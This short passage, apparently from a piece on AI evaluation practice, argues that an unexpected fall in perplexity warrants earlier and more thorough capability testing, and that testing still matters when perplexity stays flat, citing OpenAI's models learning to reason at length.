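An unexpected fall in perplexity is a good reason to test a model sooner and more thoroughly, because the base model may support abilities that its predecessors lacked. Testing is still worthwhile when perplexity barely changes. OpenAI's perplexity curve was nearly flat while its models learned to reason at length, so anyone relying on it would have missed the largest change in what those models could do.
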